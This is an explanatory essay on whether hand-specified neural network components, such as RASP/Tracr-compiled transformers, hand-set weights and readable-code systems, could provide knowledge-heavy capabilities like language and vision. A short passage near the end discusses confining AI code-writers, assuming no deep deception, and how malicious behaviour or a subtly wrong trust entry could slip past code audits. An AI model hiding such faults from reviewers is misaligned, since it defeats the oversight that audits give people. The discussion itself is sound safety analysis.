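# Whether hand-specified components could cover knowledge-heavy capabilities such as language and perception

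## What it means to write a component of an AI system by hand

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights. In almost every network now in use, a training procedure set the weights by repeatedly adjusting them until the network's output fitted a body of data. But someone who knows exactly what a network should compute can sometimes work out suitable weights and type them in. People have done this for counting, sorting, bracket matching and adding long numbers. A hand-specified component is a part whose contents a person or an AI agent chose and wrote down without fitting them to data.

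Most of what people want from AI looks very different from sorting. Understanding a sentence or recognising an object in a photograph seems to require a great deal of knowledge, and so far that knowledge has come from training. Whether hand-specified components could ever provide it is an open question, and the answer matters to anyone who wants AI systems to be designed objects.

Today's AI systems are mostly not written by hand. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts them with ordinary software. A character in a video game says a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain with any precision why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". *Chris Olah's views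 on AGI safety*, another researcher's summary of Olah's opinions, describes an alternative in which engineers design models deliberately. They would understand why their models work, use that understanding to build the next ones, and have a better idea of where those would fail. The summary compares the current situation to having only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood, in which case someone might not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge.

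Writing weights by hand would be design in the most literal sense, but it would be of little use if it worked only for tasks that a pocket calculator can already do.

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network multiplies a list of numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this many times. Developers usually set the weights by gradient descent. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures the error. It then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats. This procedure does not favour weights that a person could understand.

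Current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, this list has 12,288 numbers and passes through 96 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how transformers compute, describes layers as reading from and writing to this shared stream.

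A transformer computes with two kinds of parts. One of them, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) neuron, operates on one token position at a time. According to Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, the neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to that sum, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result and adds them to the stream. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

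Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. For each position, a head computes a score against the other positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of values from those positions. It then adds this average to the residual stream. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 such heads and 49,152 neurons.

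### How a rule becomes weights

Take the rule "give 1 if the count z has reached the threshold t, and 0 if it has not". For whole numbers, this formula carries it out exactly:

relu(z − t + 1) − relu(z − t)

When the threshold t is 5, the formula relu(z − t + 1) − relu(z − t) gives relu(3) − relu(2) = 3 − 2 = 1 for a z of 7, and relu(0) − relu(−1) = 0 − 0 = 0 for a z of 4. *Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) proves the general case for whole numbers in two lines: both terms are zero below the threshold, and the left term is exactly one more than the right from the threshold upwards. The result is not guaranteed to be 0 or 1 between whole numbers, and a z of 4.5 would give one half.

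This rule can be written as two neurons, which both read z with a weight of 1. The first adds −4 to its sum and writes its result with a weight of +1; the second adds −5 and writes with a weight of −1. These six numbers express the rule, and they were chosen without using any examples of it in action. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes a practical limit on a system that uses the same construction. The network's number format represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, so the designer has to keep intermediate values within that limit or the arithmetic can go wrong without warning.

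Thresholds are enough to build logic. A unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes AND if its threshold is 2 and OR if its threshold is 1. Subtracting an input from 1 gives NOT. These gates combine into circuits that add binary numbers. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) extends the construction to Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any algorithm, with the weights worked out directly from the machine's description. Networks can therefore express any program, given enough size and memory, but someone must already have the program to turn it into weights.

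### From a program to a transformer

Placing neurons one at a time is tedious, like writing machine code. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on single positions correspond to MLP layers. The operation *select* compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which corresponds to an attention head's pattern of weights. *Aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions, and *selector_width* counts the marks. Their compiler calculated how many layers and heads a program required, and they then trained transformers to imitate the program.

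Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, removed the training. Tracr compiles RASP programs, meaning that it translates them automatically into network weights that carry them out. A program that counts how often each token occurs takes two lines:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_tok)
```

On the input "a b a", the first line compares every token with every token. Each "a" matches both copies of "a", and "b" matches only itself. The second line counts each token's matches, giving 2, 1, 2.

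An attention head can average but cannot count, so to turn this into weights, Tracr puts a special start marker in front of every input. It also gives each possible token its own slot in the residual stream, so that an "a" has a 1 in the "a" slot and zeros in the other token slots. The attention weights give two tokens a score of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, except that the start marker always gets a 1. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before converting them into shares. The conversion is exponential, so a matching token's share is about 10⁴³ times larger than a non-matching one's, which makes the non-matching tokens negligible.

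The attention head splits its attention evenly between the matching tokens and the start marker. It averages a value that is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else. With w matches, that average is x = 1/(1 + w), and an MLP layer computes w as 1/x − 1.

| Token | Where the attention goes | Average x | Count, 1/x − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | start marker, first a, second a | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | start marker, b | 1/2 | 1 |
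| a | start marker, first a, second a | 1/3 | 2 |

Neurons cannot divide, either, but the compiler has the full vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance, so it can list every value that x might take. For numerical functions, it builds neurons that sort the input into buckets around those values and assign each bucket the right output. More generally, the compiler breaks the program into operations, replaces each one with a block that engineers built by hand, and reserves a separate slot in the stream for every variable.

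The resulting models are tiny and rather wasteful. A similar program, which reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", compiles to a model with a residual stream of 14 numbers, and Lindner and colleagues compressed it to 6 without hurting the model's performance.

### What people have compiled, and what they do not expect to

Sorting works by counting too. For each number in the input, one head and one MLP layer count how many others are smaller, and that count gives the number's place in the sorted list. For 30, 10, 20 the counts are 2, 0, 1. Another head then moves each number to its place. Bracket matching keeps a running count of opening minus closing brackets, which must never go negative and must end at zero. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the RASP paper, modifying a few of them to suit the compiler. Others have set the weights without a compiler.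 *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes doing this for SHA, a family of scrambling functions from cryptography, after numerical instability made compiling with Tracr unworkable. It also credits Ben Newhouse with a hand-made transformer for long-hand addition.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) extended the range in two ways. A RASP program runs through a fixed number of steps, whereas ALTA allows loops by running the same layer repeatedly until a stopping condition holds. ALTA also stores rules more compactly. When a function depends on several variables, Tracr builds a lookup table with a row for every combination of their values, but ALTA stores only the rules the function needs. For example, a full table for checking whether a ten-letter string is in a given vocabulary would have 26¹⁰ rows, about 141 trillion, while ALTA uses one rule per word in the vocabulary.

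With these additions, Shaw and colleagues compiled a program that correctly added every pair of numbers they sampled, with numbers of up to 50 digits. They compiled another that solves SCAN, a benchmark of artificial commands in which "jump twice" must become JUMP JUMP. It got every example right with fewer than 2,000 MLP neurons per layer, although its variables can combine in more than 10⁶⁰ ways. They also trained transformers on SCAN in the normal way, with up to 256 layers for reading the command and up to 256 for producing the output, but these did poorly on the hard test sets.

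An experiment on parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even) suggests that, for tasks of this kind, writing a component by hand can provide accuracy that training on a limited set of examples does not. Transformers trained on strings of up to 20 digits failed on strings with more ones than they had seen in training. They behaved like a program that counts the ones and looks up whether the total is odd. Such a program needs a separate entry for every total, and no training example showed what the entry for 21 should be. The hand-written programs, once compiled, made no errors.

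None of these researchers expects the method to carry over to language as a whole. Lindner and colleagues write that people "will likely never compile full-fledged language models". Part of the reason is that a language model gives a probability for each possible next token, whereas RASP programs give one definite answer. Shaw and colleagues note that ALTA does not model probabilities either. Lindner and colleagues think extending RASP could perhaps remove this limit.

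Weiss and colleagues give a more basic reason. They do not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in RASP, because these are "not realizable in any programming language". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a trained language model is a finite table of weights and a short program that multiplies them, which any programming language can express. But people have no way to find those weights except by training. The same passage makes clear that this is what Weiss and colleagues mean, since it limits RASP to tasks for which a human can encode a solution. Olah makes the same distinction in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He says that nobody can directly write a program that classifies images or translates text very accurately, but people can train a network that does.

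### Crisp algorithms and knowledge-heavy capabilities

The tasks that compile well all have a crisp algorithm, meaning a short, complete procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input. Language and vision are knowledge-heavy capabilities that depend on very many facts, patterns and exceptions, and no such procedure is known for them. A great deal of effort has not produced a compact account of English or of how objects look, but nobody has proved that one cannot exist.

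Long multiplication is easy to specify by hand because the whole method fits on a page, the same rules apply to the thousandth digit as to the third, and anyone can check the answer.

English plurals are less tidy. A few rules cover most nouns: add -s, or -es after a hissing sound, and change a final -y after a consonant to -ies. *Mice*, *children* and *sheep* break these rules, and spelling doesn't determine the endings in pairs such as *potatoes* and *photos* or *leaves* and *roofs*. A patient person could still write down nearly all of this as a few rules and a list of exceptions.

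No core set of rules covers word senses. "The bank was closed" is probably about money and "the bank was muddy" about a river. A writer could record that mud goes with rivers, but that rule would fail on a sentence saying the bank was muddy for weeks after the flood reached the high street. Each clue has exceptions, which depend on further facts about floods, streets and buildings. Even much smaller problems of this sort need tables. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) gives a RASP program for a benchmark with a small English vocabulary. The program must first look up each word's part of speech and up to four verb types, because a single word such as "liked" can play several roles.

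Writing a rule to recognise a chair is harder still, because the input is a grid of brightness values. The definition "a seat with a back and legs" leaves out beanbags and office chairs on a single column. Even for the chairs it covers, nobody could apply it to the grid without first specifying what a leg is in terms of brightness values, from any angle and in any light, including when a table hides most of it.

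Writing a component by hand requires a specification, a statement of what the component must do that is complete enough to build it from. Length alone is a poor guide to whether a specification can be turned into weights. A telephone directory is far longer than the rules for plurals, but converting it would be straightforward because the entries are all there and ALTA can store each as one rule. No one has a specification like this for recognising chairs. The closest substitute is a large set of labelled photographs, which is training data.

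### Four things that go by the name "hand-specified"

Arguments about written components easily go astray because the phrase covers four different things.

Writing a component by hand can mean writing an algorithm. For example, the writer of the token counter specified a procedure that gives correct answers for inputs the writer never considered.

Writing a component by hand can mean writing a list of facts. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* describes an amateur project to set the weights of language networks by hand, without gradient descent. The author got one network, a transformer, to translate about 150 simple sentences from English into French, and another to judge whether film-review-style sentences were positive or negative. Most of what the author wrote is vocabulary. The entry for "him" marks it as a masculine, singular, third-person pronoun in the accusative case. The list for judging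 reviews marks "good", "great" and "funny" as positive and "bad" and "horrible" as negative, and a few rules handle words such as "not" and "very". A list of facts is as easy to compile as an algorithm, but it covers only what somebody put in it. The review list, for example, has no entry for "excellent". The author thought the approach could scale up drastically and guessed that matching a trained transformer of similar size might take several person-years, but a corpus of 150 sentences is weak evidence for that guess.

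A hand-written component can also be a designed feature. A person chooses what the network should measure, and training usually determines what the measurements mean. For example, a simple edge detector places the weights −1, 0 and +1 on three neighbouring pixels. On brightness values of 20, 20 and 200 it gives 180, a strong sign of an edge, and on 20, 20 and 20 it gives 0. Someone with some understanding of images can write this detector without knowing anything about the objects in them, such as chairs.

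The remaining meaning, and the one most likely to mislead, is a part copied from a trained network. Chawla and Dhiman trained a small story generator on 50 million characters of simple stories, restricting it to whole-number arithmetic so that the result could be reproduced exactly. Their compiler then turned its 5.7 million nonzero weights into 40 extra layers of a conversational model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the runs they tested, the copy's text matched the original's character for character. The compiler determined where every weight went, but the knowledge of how stories go came from gradient descent. The experiment is good evidence that compiled weights can hold some knowledge of language, but it is no evidence that a person could have written that knowledge by hand. A copied part therefore does not count as a hand-specified component in the sense defined above.

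The writer need not be human in any of these cases. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers have used the term "weight-space programming" since November 2026 for having a large language model read and write another network's weights directly.

There are three views on how much hand-specified components can cover. The first is that the knowledge behind language and perception has to be learned from data, so people could write only precisely defined algorithms and small tables by hand. The second is that people, probably with a lot of help from AI, could write a whole system as readable code. The third is that hand-written modules should go inside trained models, as when the agent in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) added exact addition to small language models. The knowledge of language would then come from the host model's existing training.

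## The case that language and perception must be learned from data

The argument that knowledge-heavy capabilities have to be learned rarely appears in one place. Philosophers, linguists and engineers supplied its parts, mostly while arguing about something else, and most of them wrote before anyone could compile a program into a transformer. Put together, it has five steps:

1. To write a component, the writer needs a specification of what it must do.
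2. Nobody has a complete specification of language or perception apart from the data.
3. Asking people won't produce one, because they cannot state most of what they know.
4. Collecting the parts they can state won't produce one either, because the parts interact and have exceptions.
5. Learning improves with more data and computing power, while writing improves only with the writer's effort, so writing falls further behind.

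### A component needs a specification

*On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig's reply to the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of statistical models of language at a 2011 symposium, has an example that shows how little this step requires. When the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice shakes hands with every other, so n justices make n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. Someone who dislikes formulas could instead use a table of the number of handshakes for 0 to 9 justices: 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36.

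The formula and the table describe the same function, and a compiler could turn either into weights. They differ only if Congress adds a tenth justice, in which case the formula gives 45 and the table has no entry. Either is a good specification as long as it covers every input the component will receive.

Training needs examples and a way to measure error, but not a specification. A person could also try to work without a specification, by typing in some weights, testing them on examples and changing whatever came out wrong, but that would still be fitting weights to data, only more slowly. The first step is therefore close to true by definition, and the argument depends on the other four.

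### Nobody has a specification for reading or seeing

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that a grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages and is still informal and incomplete. Grammar also leaves out most of what a reader does. In their example, the string "HP" in a table on a web page means Helmerich & Payne if the column lists stock ticker symbols, but probably means Hewlett-Packard if it lists large technology companies. Someone could write both rules by hand, but would then need rules for identifying the kind of column, which depends on other entries that can be ambiguous in the same way. "Joe's Pizza" would be even harder to write rules for, because hundreds of businesses have that name and new ones keep opening.

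The ambiguity is a harder problem for a written list than the new pizzerias are. A list goes out of date when new pizzerias open, but so does a trained model whose weights stay fixed after release, and the list is at least easy to amend.

People have already written half of the specification for vision. Rendering programs such as Pixar's RenderMan turn a description of a scene into an image, using a great deal of optics written as ordinary code. Perception has to work out the scene from the image, and optics alone doesn't determine the scene. In a simplified model, the brightness of a pixel is the amount of light falling on a surface times the fraction the surface reflects. A brightness of 40 could be white paper reflecting 80% of a dim light of 50, or dark cloth reflecting 10% of a bright light of 400. To choose between them, a system has to know which is more likely, given everything else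 in the picture.

Norvig similarly argues that definite rules could perhaps describe how a speaker picks words for a meaning, but a listener gets a noisy, ambiguous signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant. The specification therefore lacks a very large set of likelihoods about what people tend to say and which things tend to occur together.

A person can write down a likelihood by hand, and Norvig notes that most probabilistic models, but not all, are trained. The difficulty is knowing what numbers to write. A crude model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, where the probability of each word depends on the two before it, has 100,000³ probabilities, or 10¹⁵. The only feasible way to get them is to take them from data, by counting word sequences in text and estimating probabilities for the many sequences that never occur.

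### People know more than they can state

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic statement of this step in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a face they know from a thousand others, but usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi acknowledged that a witness could convey some of this knowledge by putting together a suspect's face from a police kit of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But the witness still has to match the remembered nose to one in the kit, and can't say how they do that either.

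Norvig observes that English speakers call an important football match "the big game", never "the large game". Hardly anyone would think to mention this if asked to write down their knowledge of English, but they would notice at once if someone said "the large game". Norvig thinks an adult speaker knows billions of such facts.

Training avoids this problem because people don't have to state what they know for a model to learn it from the text they write. In 1957 Chomsky argued that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although neither had ever occurred in an English speaker's experience. Two statistical models trained on text have since distinguished the two orders without being given any rules of grammar. Fernando Pereira trained a simple model on newspaper text, and it made the grammatical order about 200,000 times more probable.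 Norvig repeated this with a cruder model and books from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky's sentence was in print, and still got a factor of about 10,000.

Still, when people can't state something they know, someone else may be able to. Few English speakers could explain how they pronounce the plural ending, but they follow a precise rule that linguists can state in a sentence: "iz" after a hissing sound, as in *horses*, "s" after other voiceless consonants, as in *cats*, and "z" everywhere else, as in *dogs*. Polanyi's observation is therefore strong evidence against getting a specification by interviewing people, but much weaker evidence against getting one by studying them from outside. Nobody knows how much of language could be specified that way.

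Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, raised the further difficulty of telling which facts are relevant in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), using the example of a bet on a horse race. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age and past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. Someone who hears about the fight sees that it matters without having learned a rule about fights and racing. A program would need facts about plants, allergies and how people behave after a fight with their employer, and some way to tell which of them matter to the race.

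Dreyfus offered such cases as limits on what computers could do. Language models can now readily connect a jockey's quarrel with a horse's chances, so that conclusion no longer holds. But they learned to do this through training. Programmers still can't specify the ability by hand, because almost any fact could turn out to be relevant and they can't list the relevant ones in advance.

### Rules that are right separately can be wrong together

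Schoolchildren learn to spell with the rule "i before e, except after c". Norvig checked it against a trillion words of English text. The table gives the share of all words that contain each pattern.

| Pattern | Share of words |
|---|---|
| "ie" after c (*science*, *society*) | 0.14% |
| "ei" after c (*receive*) | 0.05% |
| "ie" elsewhere (*field*) | 1.63% |
| "ei" elsewhere (*their*) | 0.41% |

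Always writing "ie" is right for 1.77 of the 2.23 percentage points, or about 79% of the time. Adding "except after c" lowers this to 0.05 + 1.63 = 1.68 points, or about 75%. "Ie" does lose some of its lead over "ei" after c, but *science*, *society*, *ancient* and *species* are common enough to keep it ahead. Someone who wrote the rule from memorable cases such as *receive* would have no reason to suspect, without counting, that the exception makes it less accurate.

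Spelling can be specified by hand without rules, because a dictionary lists the words. The argument for learning from data is much stronger where cases combine in too many ways for anyone to list them.

Suppose a component has to decide whether "bass" means a fish or an instrument, and the two meanings are equally common. If "lake" appears nearby, the fish is four times as likely as the instrument, and the same holds for "boat". Someone writing rules by hand might multiply these odds and get 16 to 1 when both words appear, which is correct only if the clues are independent. If "lake" and "boat" almost always appear together, the second word adds almost nothing and the odds stay near 4 to 1, so combining two accurate rules gives a badly overconfident estimate. With 20 clues, the rule writer would have 190 pairs to check for this problem, in addition to any groups of three.

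Gradient descent deals with this by adjusting all the weights to fit the same examples, so the weight is divided among clues that occur together. A person who sets one weight at a time has to revise the others afterward.

Rules that give only yes-or-no answers also handle rare usage badly. Dictionaries list *quake* as a verb that takes no object, but Norvig cites the real sentence "It quaked her bowels." A grammar writer can dismiss this as an error or allow *quake* to take an object, which tends to let in many sentences that nobody would say. A probabilistic model instead gives such uses a low probability. This is a good argument against all-or-nothing grammars, which suit compilers like Tracr because the compiled programs give definite answers, but not against writing rules by hand, since a person could record that the use is rare.

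### Learning grows with data, writing with effort

Even if a specification could be written in principle, writing it would be very expensive. Halevy and colleagues cite Project Halo, which encoded the knowledge in a chemistry textbook so that a program could reason with it. The project did this very well, but it cost $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would cost $10 quadrillion.

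Learning can use data that already exists. Halevy and colleagues describe a system by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The results were poor with thousands of photographs, but the same algorithm worked quite well with millions, and no one had to write anything new about streets or skies.

The best-known version of this step is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The essay describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning methods that use much more computation. Sutton's main explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper,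 which favours methods that can use more of it. He adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so developers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

Sutton's evidence shows which approach won, but not that the losing one was impossible. He writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. The contrast is also not quite between writing and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, a precisely defined algorithm that people wrote, and learning played no big role in it. In that case, a general procedure written by people beat written knowledge about chess.

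This matters because a hand-specified component that did somewhat worse than a trained one could still be worth having if people understood it. The better performance of learned systems would count against such a component only if the gap were large, and *The Bitter Lesson* does not measure the gap. The argument that language and perception must be learned therefore also depends on the claims about missing specifications, unstated knowledge and interacting rules.

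Halevy and colleagues also warn against a false choice between hand-coded logic and statistics. Choosing a language for representing knowledge is a separate problem from filling it with content. In the 1980s, teams of graduate students filled logical representations by hand, but a program can also learn their contents from data. The case for learning is about where the content comes from, so it doesn't rule out a readable format.

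### What people still design

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that successful networks contain more human design than Sutton's story suggests. Image recognition, the great success of deep learning at the time, used convolution, in which a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. People designed convolution this way because they knew an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

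For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer that connects every input pixel to every output pixel has 100 million weights, while a convolution with a 3 by 3 filter has nine. Brooks thinks that making networks learn this fact about images would be pedantic and would multiply the cost of training many times. Sutton had already granted that modern vision networks keep convolution, so he and Brooks disagree mainly about how much these facts matter.

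Transformers also have hand-designed parts of this kind. Attention scores alone don't depend on word order, so a transformer that relied only on them would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, fixed this by adding sine and cosine values, calculated from a formula, at each position, and found that learned values worked about equally well. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, is also partly handwritten. The tokeniser for GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has a handwritten rule that separates English contraction endings such as *'s*, *'t* and *'ll*, but most of its vocabulary comes from counting which sequences of characters are frequent.

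These hand-specified parts work, but they deal with the layout of the input, such as where a pixel is or where a word ends, and contain almost no knowledge about what the input means. They show that some of a language or vision system can be written by hand, but they aren't evidence that the rest can be.

Brooks goes further with the example of colour. Some pieces of tape on a stop sign led one network to read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can judge a surface's real colour under different lighting. Engineers could build in a stage that judges colour this way, or assemble a training set large enough to teach the network to do it. Brooks says the training set is "just as much building knowledge in", and that calling it learning only hides the human work.

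That is true of the amount of work, but labelling is a different kind of work. A person who labels a photograph "chair" doesn't have to say what makes something a chair. Labelling uses the knowledge that Polanyi thought people could not state, so it can succeed where writing a definition fails.

### Language models and the bitter lesson

Sutton doesn't treat language models as the best evidence for his view, though they might seem to be. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that they clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He gave the same mixed assessment in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and added that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge in principle, but that people who are fond of it have tended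 to neglect learning.

ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that scaling up language models made them more dependent on human knowledge, because people have to write the text, whereas a program that plays Go can generate any number of games. The essay compares the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand with the current practice of selecting training data to suit particular tests, in which developers supply hundreds of examples of each pattern instead.

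So people did write down the knowledge that language models learn, but as sentences for other people to read. The claim that this knowledge "must be learned from data" means just that training is the only known way to turn those sentences into a working component.

According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton can imagine an AI whose core architecture is "something like five pages of code", and he predicted that future textbooks would accept building in some domain knowledge. The five pages would contain a learning algorithm, and the system would learn nearly everything it knew about the world by running it.

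### Which steps could fail

Writing a component requires a specification by definition, so an experiment is unlikely to overturn this step of the argument, while the other steps are empirical.

So far, nobody has produced a specification of language or perception. A written account of word senses that worked as well on new text as a trained model would refute that claim for that part of language, even if the rest remained unspecified.

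The claim that people can't state what they know is well supported, but it is about people describing their own abilities. It would matter less if researchers could extract the knowledge from trained networks, or if an AI could write the rules without interviewing anyone.

A rule writer can measure how badly separate rules interfere by adding rules and testing the set on fresh text. The interference is manageable if accuracy keeps rising, but not if new rules break more cases than they fix, as "except after c" does when added to "i before e."

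The claim that the supply of hand-written components grows only with the writer's effort looks the most vulnerable, because it assumes a human writer. Patel asked Sutton whether handcrafted solutions might make sense once there are millions of AI researchers, whose number grows with computing power. Sutton was doubtful, and pointed out that the game-playing program AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge. But he also called the bitter lesson an observation about one period of history, which "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". If AI agents can write good components, more computing power will produce more of them. Those agents would still have learned language from training, so their success would show that the knowledge can be written down, but not that anyone could have done so without first learning it from data.

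## The case that a whole system could be written as readable code

Some people have proposed having AI agents write an entire AI system as ordinary source code that people could read, test and change. Because agents would do the writing, human effort would no longer be the main limit.

An early version of the idea appears in *Search versus design*, which contrasts two kinds of engineering. In search, an engineer states an objective and a procedure tries huge numbers of candidates, as in machine learning. In design, an engineer builds a thing from parts and shapes each part so that it has a short, accurate description. A database user, for example, can think about rows and tables without thinking about the bits underneath. The essay calls for automating design so that it too can scale with computing power, though it concedes that nobody knew how to design a program that tells cats from dogs.

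### Building an AI through pull requests

Segerie and Gédéon proposed a way to automate writing a system as readable code in *Constructability* (2024). Their method relies on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that reviewers check before accepting them. A language model helps write a first version of the system in plain code. The system then attempts a task, in a simulation if mistakes would be serious, and the model proposes an edit that fixes a failure or adds a feature. Automatic tests and other language models check the edit, people review it, and the process repeats. People can read each change, unlike the small adjustments that gradient descent makes to all of a model's weights.

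Segerie and Gédéon want many narrow systems instead of a single general one. A household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. They would prefer plain code throughout, but they think deep learning is probably still necessary for capable systems. They therefore accept hybrid systems, in which small networks trained on narrow tasks handle the tasks that nobody can yet write code for.

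Proponents' best precedent is the chess engine Stockfish, which was superhuman before it used any deep learning. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 Elo points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. This is good evidence that a written program can improve greatly without becoming unmanageably large. But chess has exact rules, and Stockfish, like Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, gets much of its strength from search. For language, proponents cite Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it is a weaker precedent because it used machine learning to weigh the evidence for its answers.

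They also estimate how much code a person's knowledge would take. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, they would take 100 million lines of code, roughly the size they give for the macOS operating system. AI agents could plausibly write that much. But the estimate assumes that ten lines are enough for a concept, and nobody has written code of any length that captures the concept "chair".

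Segerie and Gédéon don't think *The Bitter Lesson* undermines their argument. They read Sutton as showing that AI needs computation and search, and a large number of AI programmers would use plenty of both. This addresses Sutton's point about scale but not his advice to build in only the methods for discovering knowledge, since their programmers would write down the knowledge itself.

They list image recognition among the things that may be hard to encode, and they leave open whether any modular, readable system could match AlphaZero at Go or a language model as old as GPT-2. In the discussion under their post, they considered two ways to get a language model written in plain code. They thought that having one model write a stronger successor would be feasible but unsafe, and that taking GPT-5 apart step by step would be very hard.

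### The flower prototype

Segerie and Gédéon tested the idea on one class of photographs, mostly daisies, from the image collection ImageNet. They wrote down a hierarchy of parts in which a plant has a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and a flower head has petals and a central disk. Software cut the photographs into segments. They sorted the segments into petals, leaves and so on by hand, because the language model they had hoped to use was too unreliable. They then trained a tiny network to recognise each part, and further small networks to combine the results.

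The finished system was right 76% of the time on a set in which half the pictures showed the flower. An ordinary network with about 1,000 weights got 92%, so splitting the task into readable parts tripled the error rate, from 8% to 24%. But the split let the researchers see that the disk detector had misfired on a particular image, and replace the petal detector with one from a separate training run without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

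This is modest evidence that people can divide a vision system into parts they can inspect and swap. It isn't evidence that people can write those parts, because the system learned what a petal looks like through gradient descent, even though people specified that flowers have petals.

### Safety, and hidden faults in the code

Segerie and Gédéon's main reason for wanting readable code is safety. Reviewers could look for the part of a program that sets its aims, test each module separately, and trace a fault to the change that introduced it. The AI that writes the code would itself be a trained network that nobody fully understands, so it would stay confined to a laboratory and only audited code would leave. The plan depends on an international agreement to keep all powerful AI systems confined, which they admit looks unstable. They also assume, provisionally, that there is no deep deception,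 and they consider their argument for safety weaker than their argument for feasibility.

A commenter on the proposal said the audit may be harder than it looks. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent or seems to contain an honest mistake. The commenter concluded that complete protection against malicious code would require protection against all bugs. One suggested remedy was to restrict what the AI may write. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for instance, has coding rules that forbid recursion and require nearly every loop to have a limit that a tool can check.

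Such rules would help with algorithms but much less with a component made of knowledge, where a fault can be an ordinary-looking entry. For example, a table might wrongly record that messages containing a certain phrase come from a trusted person. The table would break no coding rule, and a reviewer would have to know who sends such messages to notice the error.

Another commenter asked for a demonstration on text, and suggested rewriting one of the tiny language models that produce simple children's stories. That would have tested the proposal better than the flower example, because generating stories requires some knowledge of how people behave.

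### Cognitive software

The AI company Conjecture has a related plan for "cognitive software". Its *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance* defines this as programs for tasks that someone could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but could not express in ordinary code. The plan starts with hosting tools and a new programming language. Conjecture then wants to combine many small programs, teach models new knowledge one piece at a time, and finally write programs that imitate human reasoning.

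One of the roadmap's example programs is a single line that prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal. Anyone can read the line, but the knowledge of which mammals are fluffy is in the trained model. In most of the roadmap, written instructions similarly control how learned knowledge is used.

Conjecture accepts that some things are a poor fit for code. It thinks styles and "vibes" would be too painful to write down and maintain, and that some facts belong inside the model. For these it imagines an "Empty Language Model", which would first learn patterns of language without facts. Developers would then add facts one by one and check what the model inferred from each. Conjecture says it can't currently afford to build a true one, so it studies smaller adjustments to existing models.

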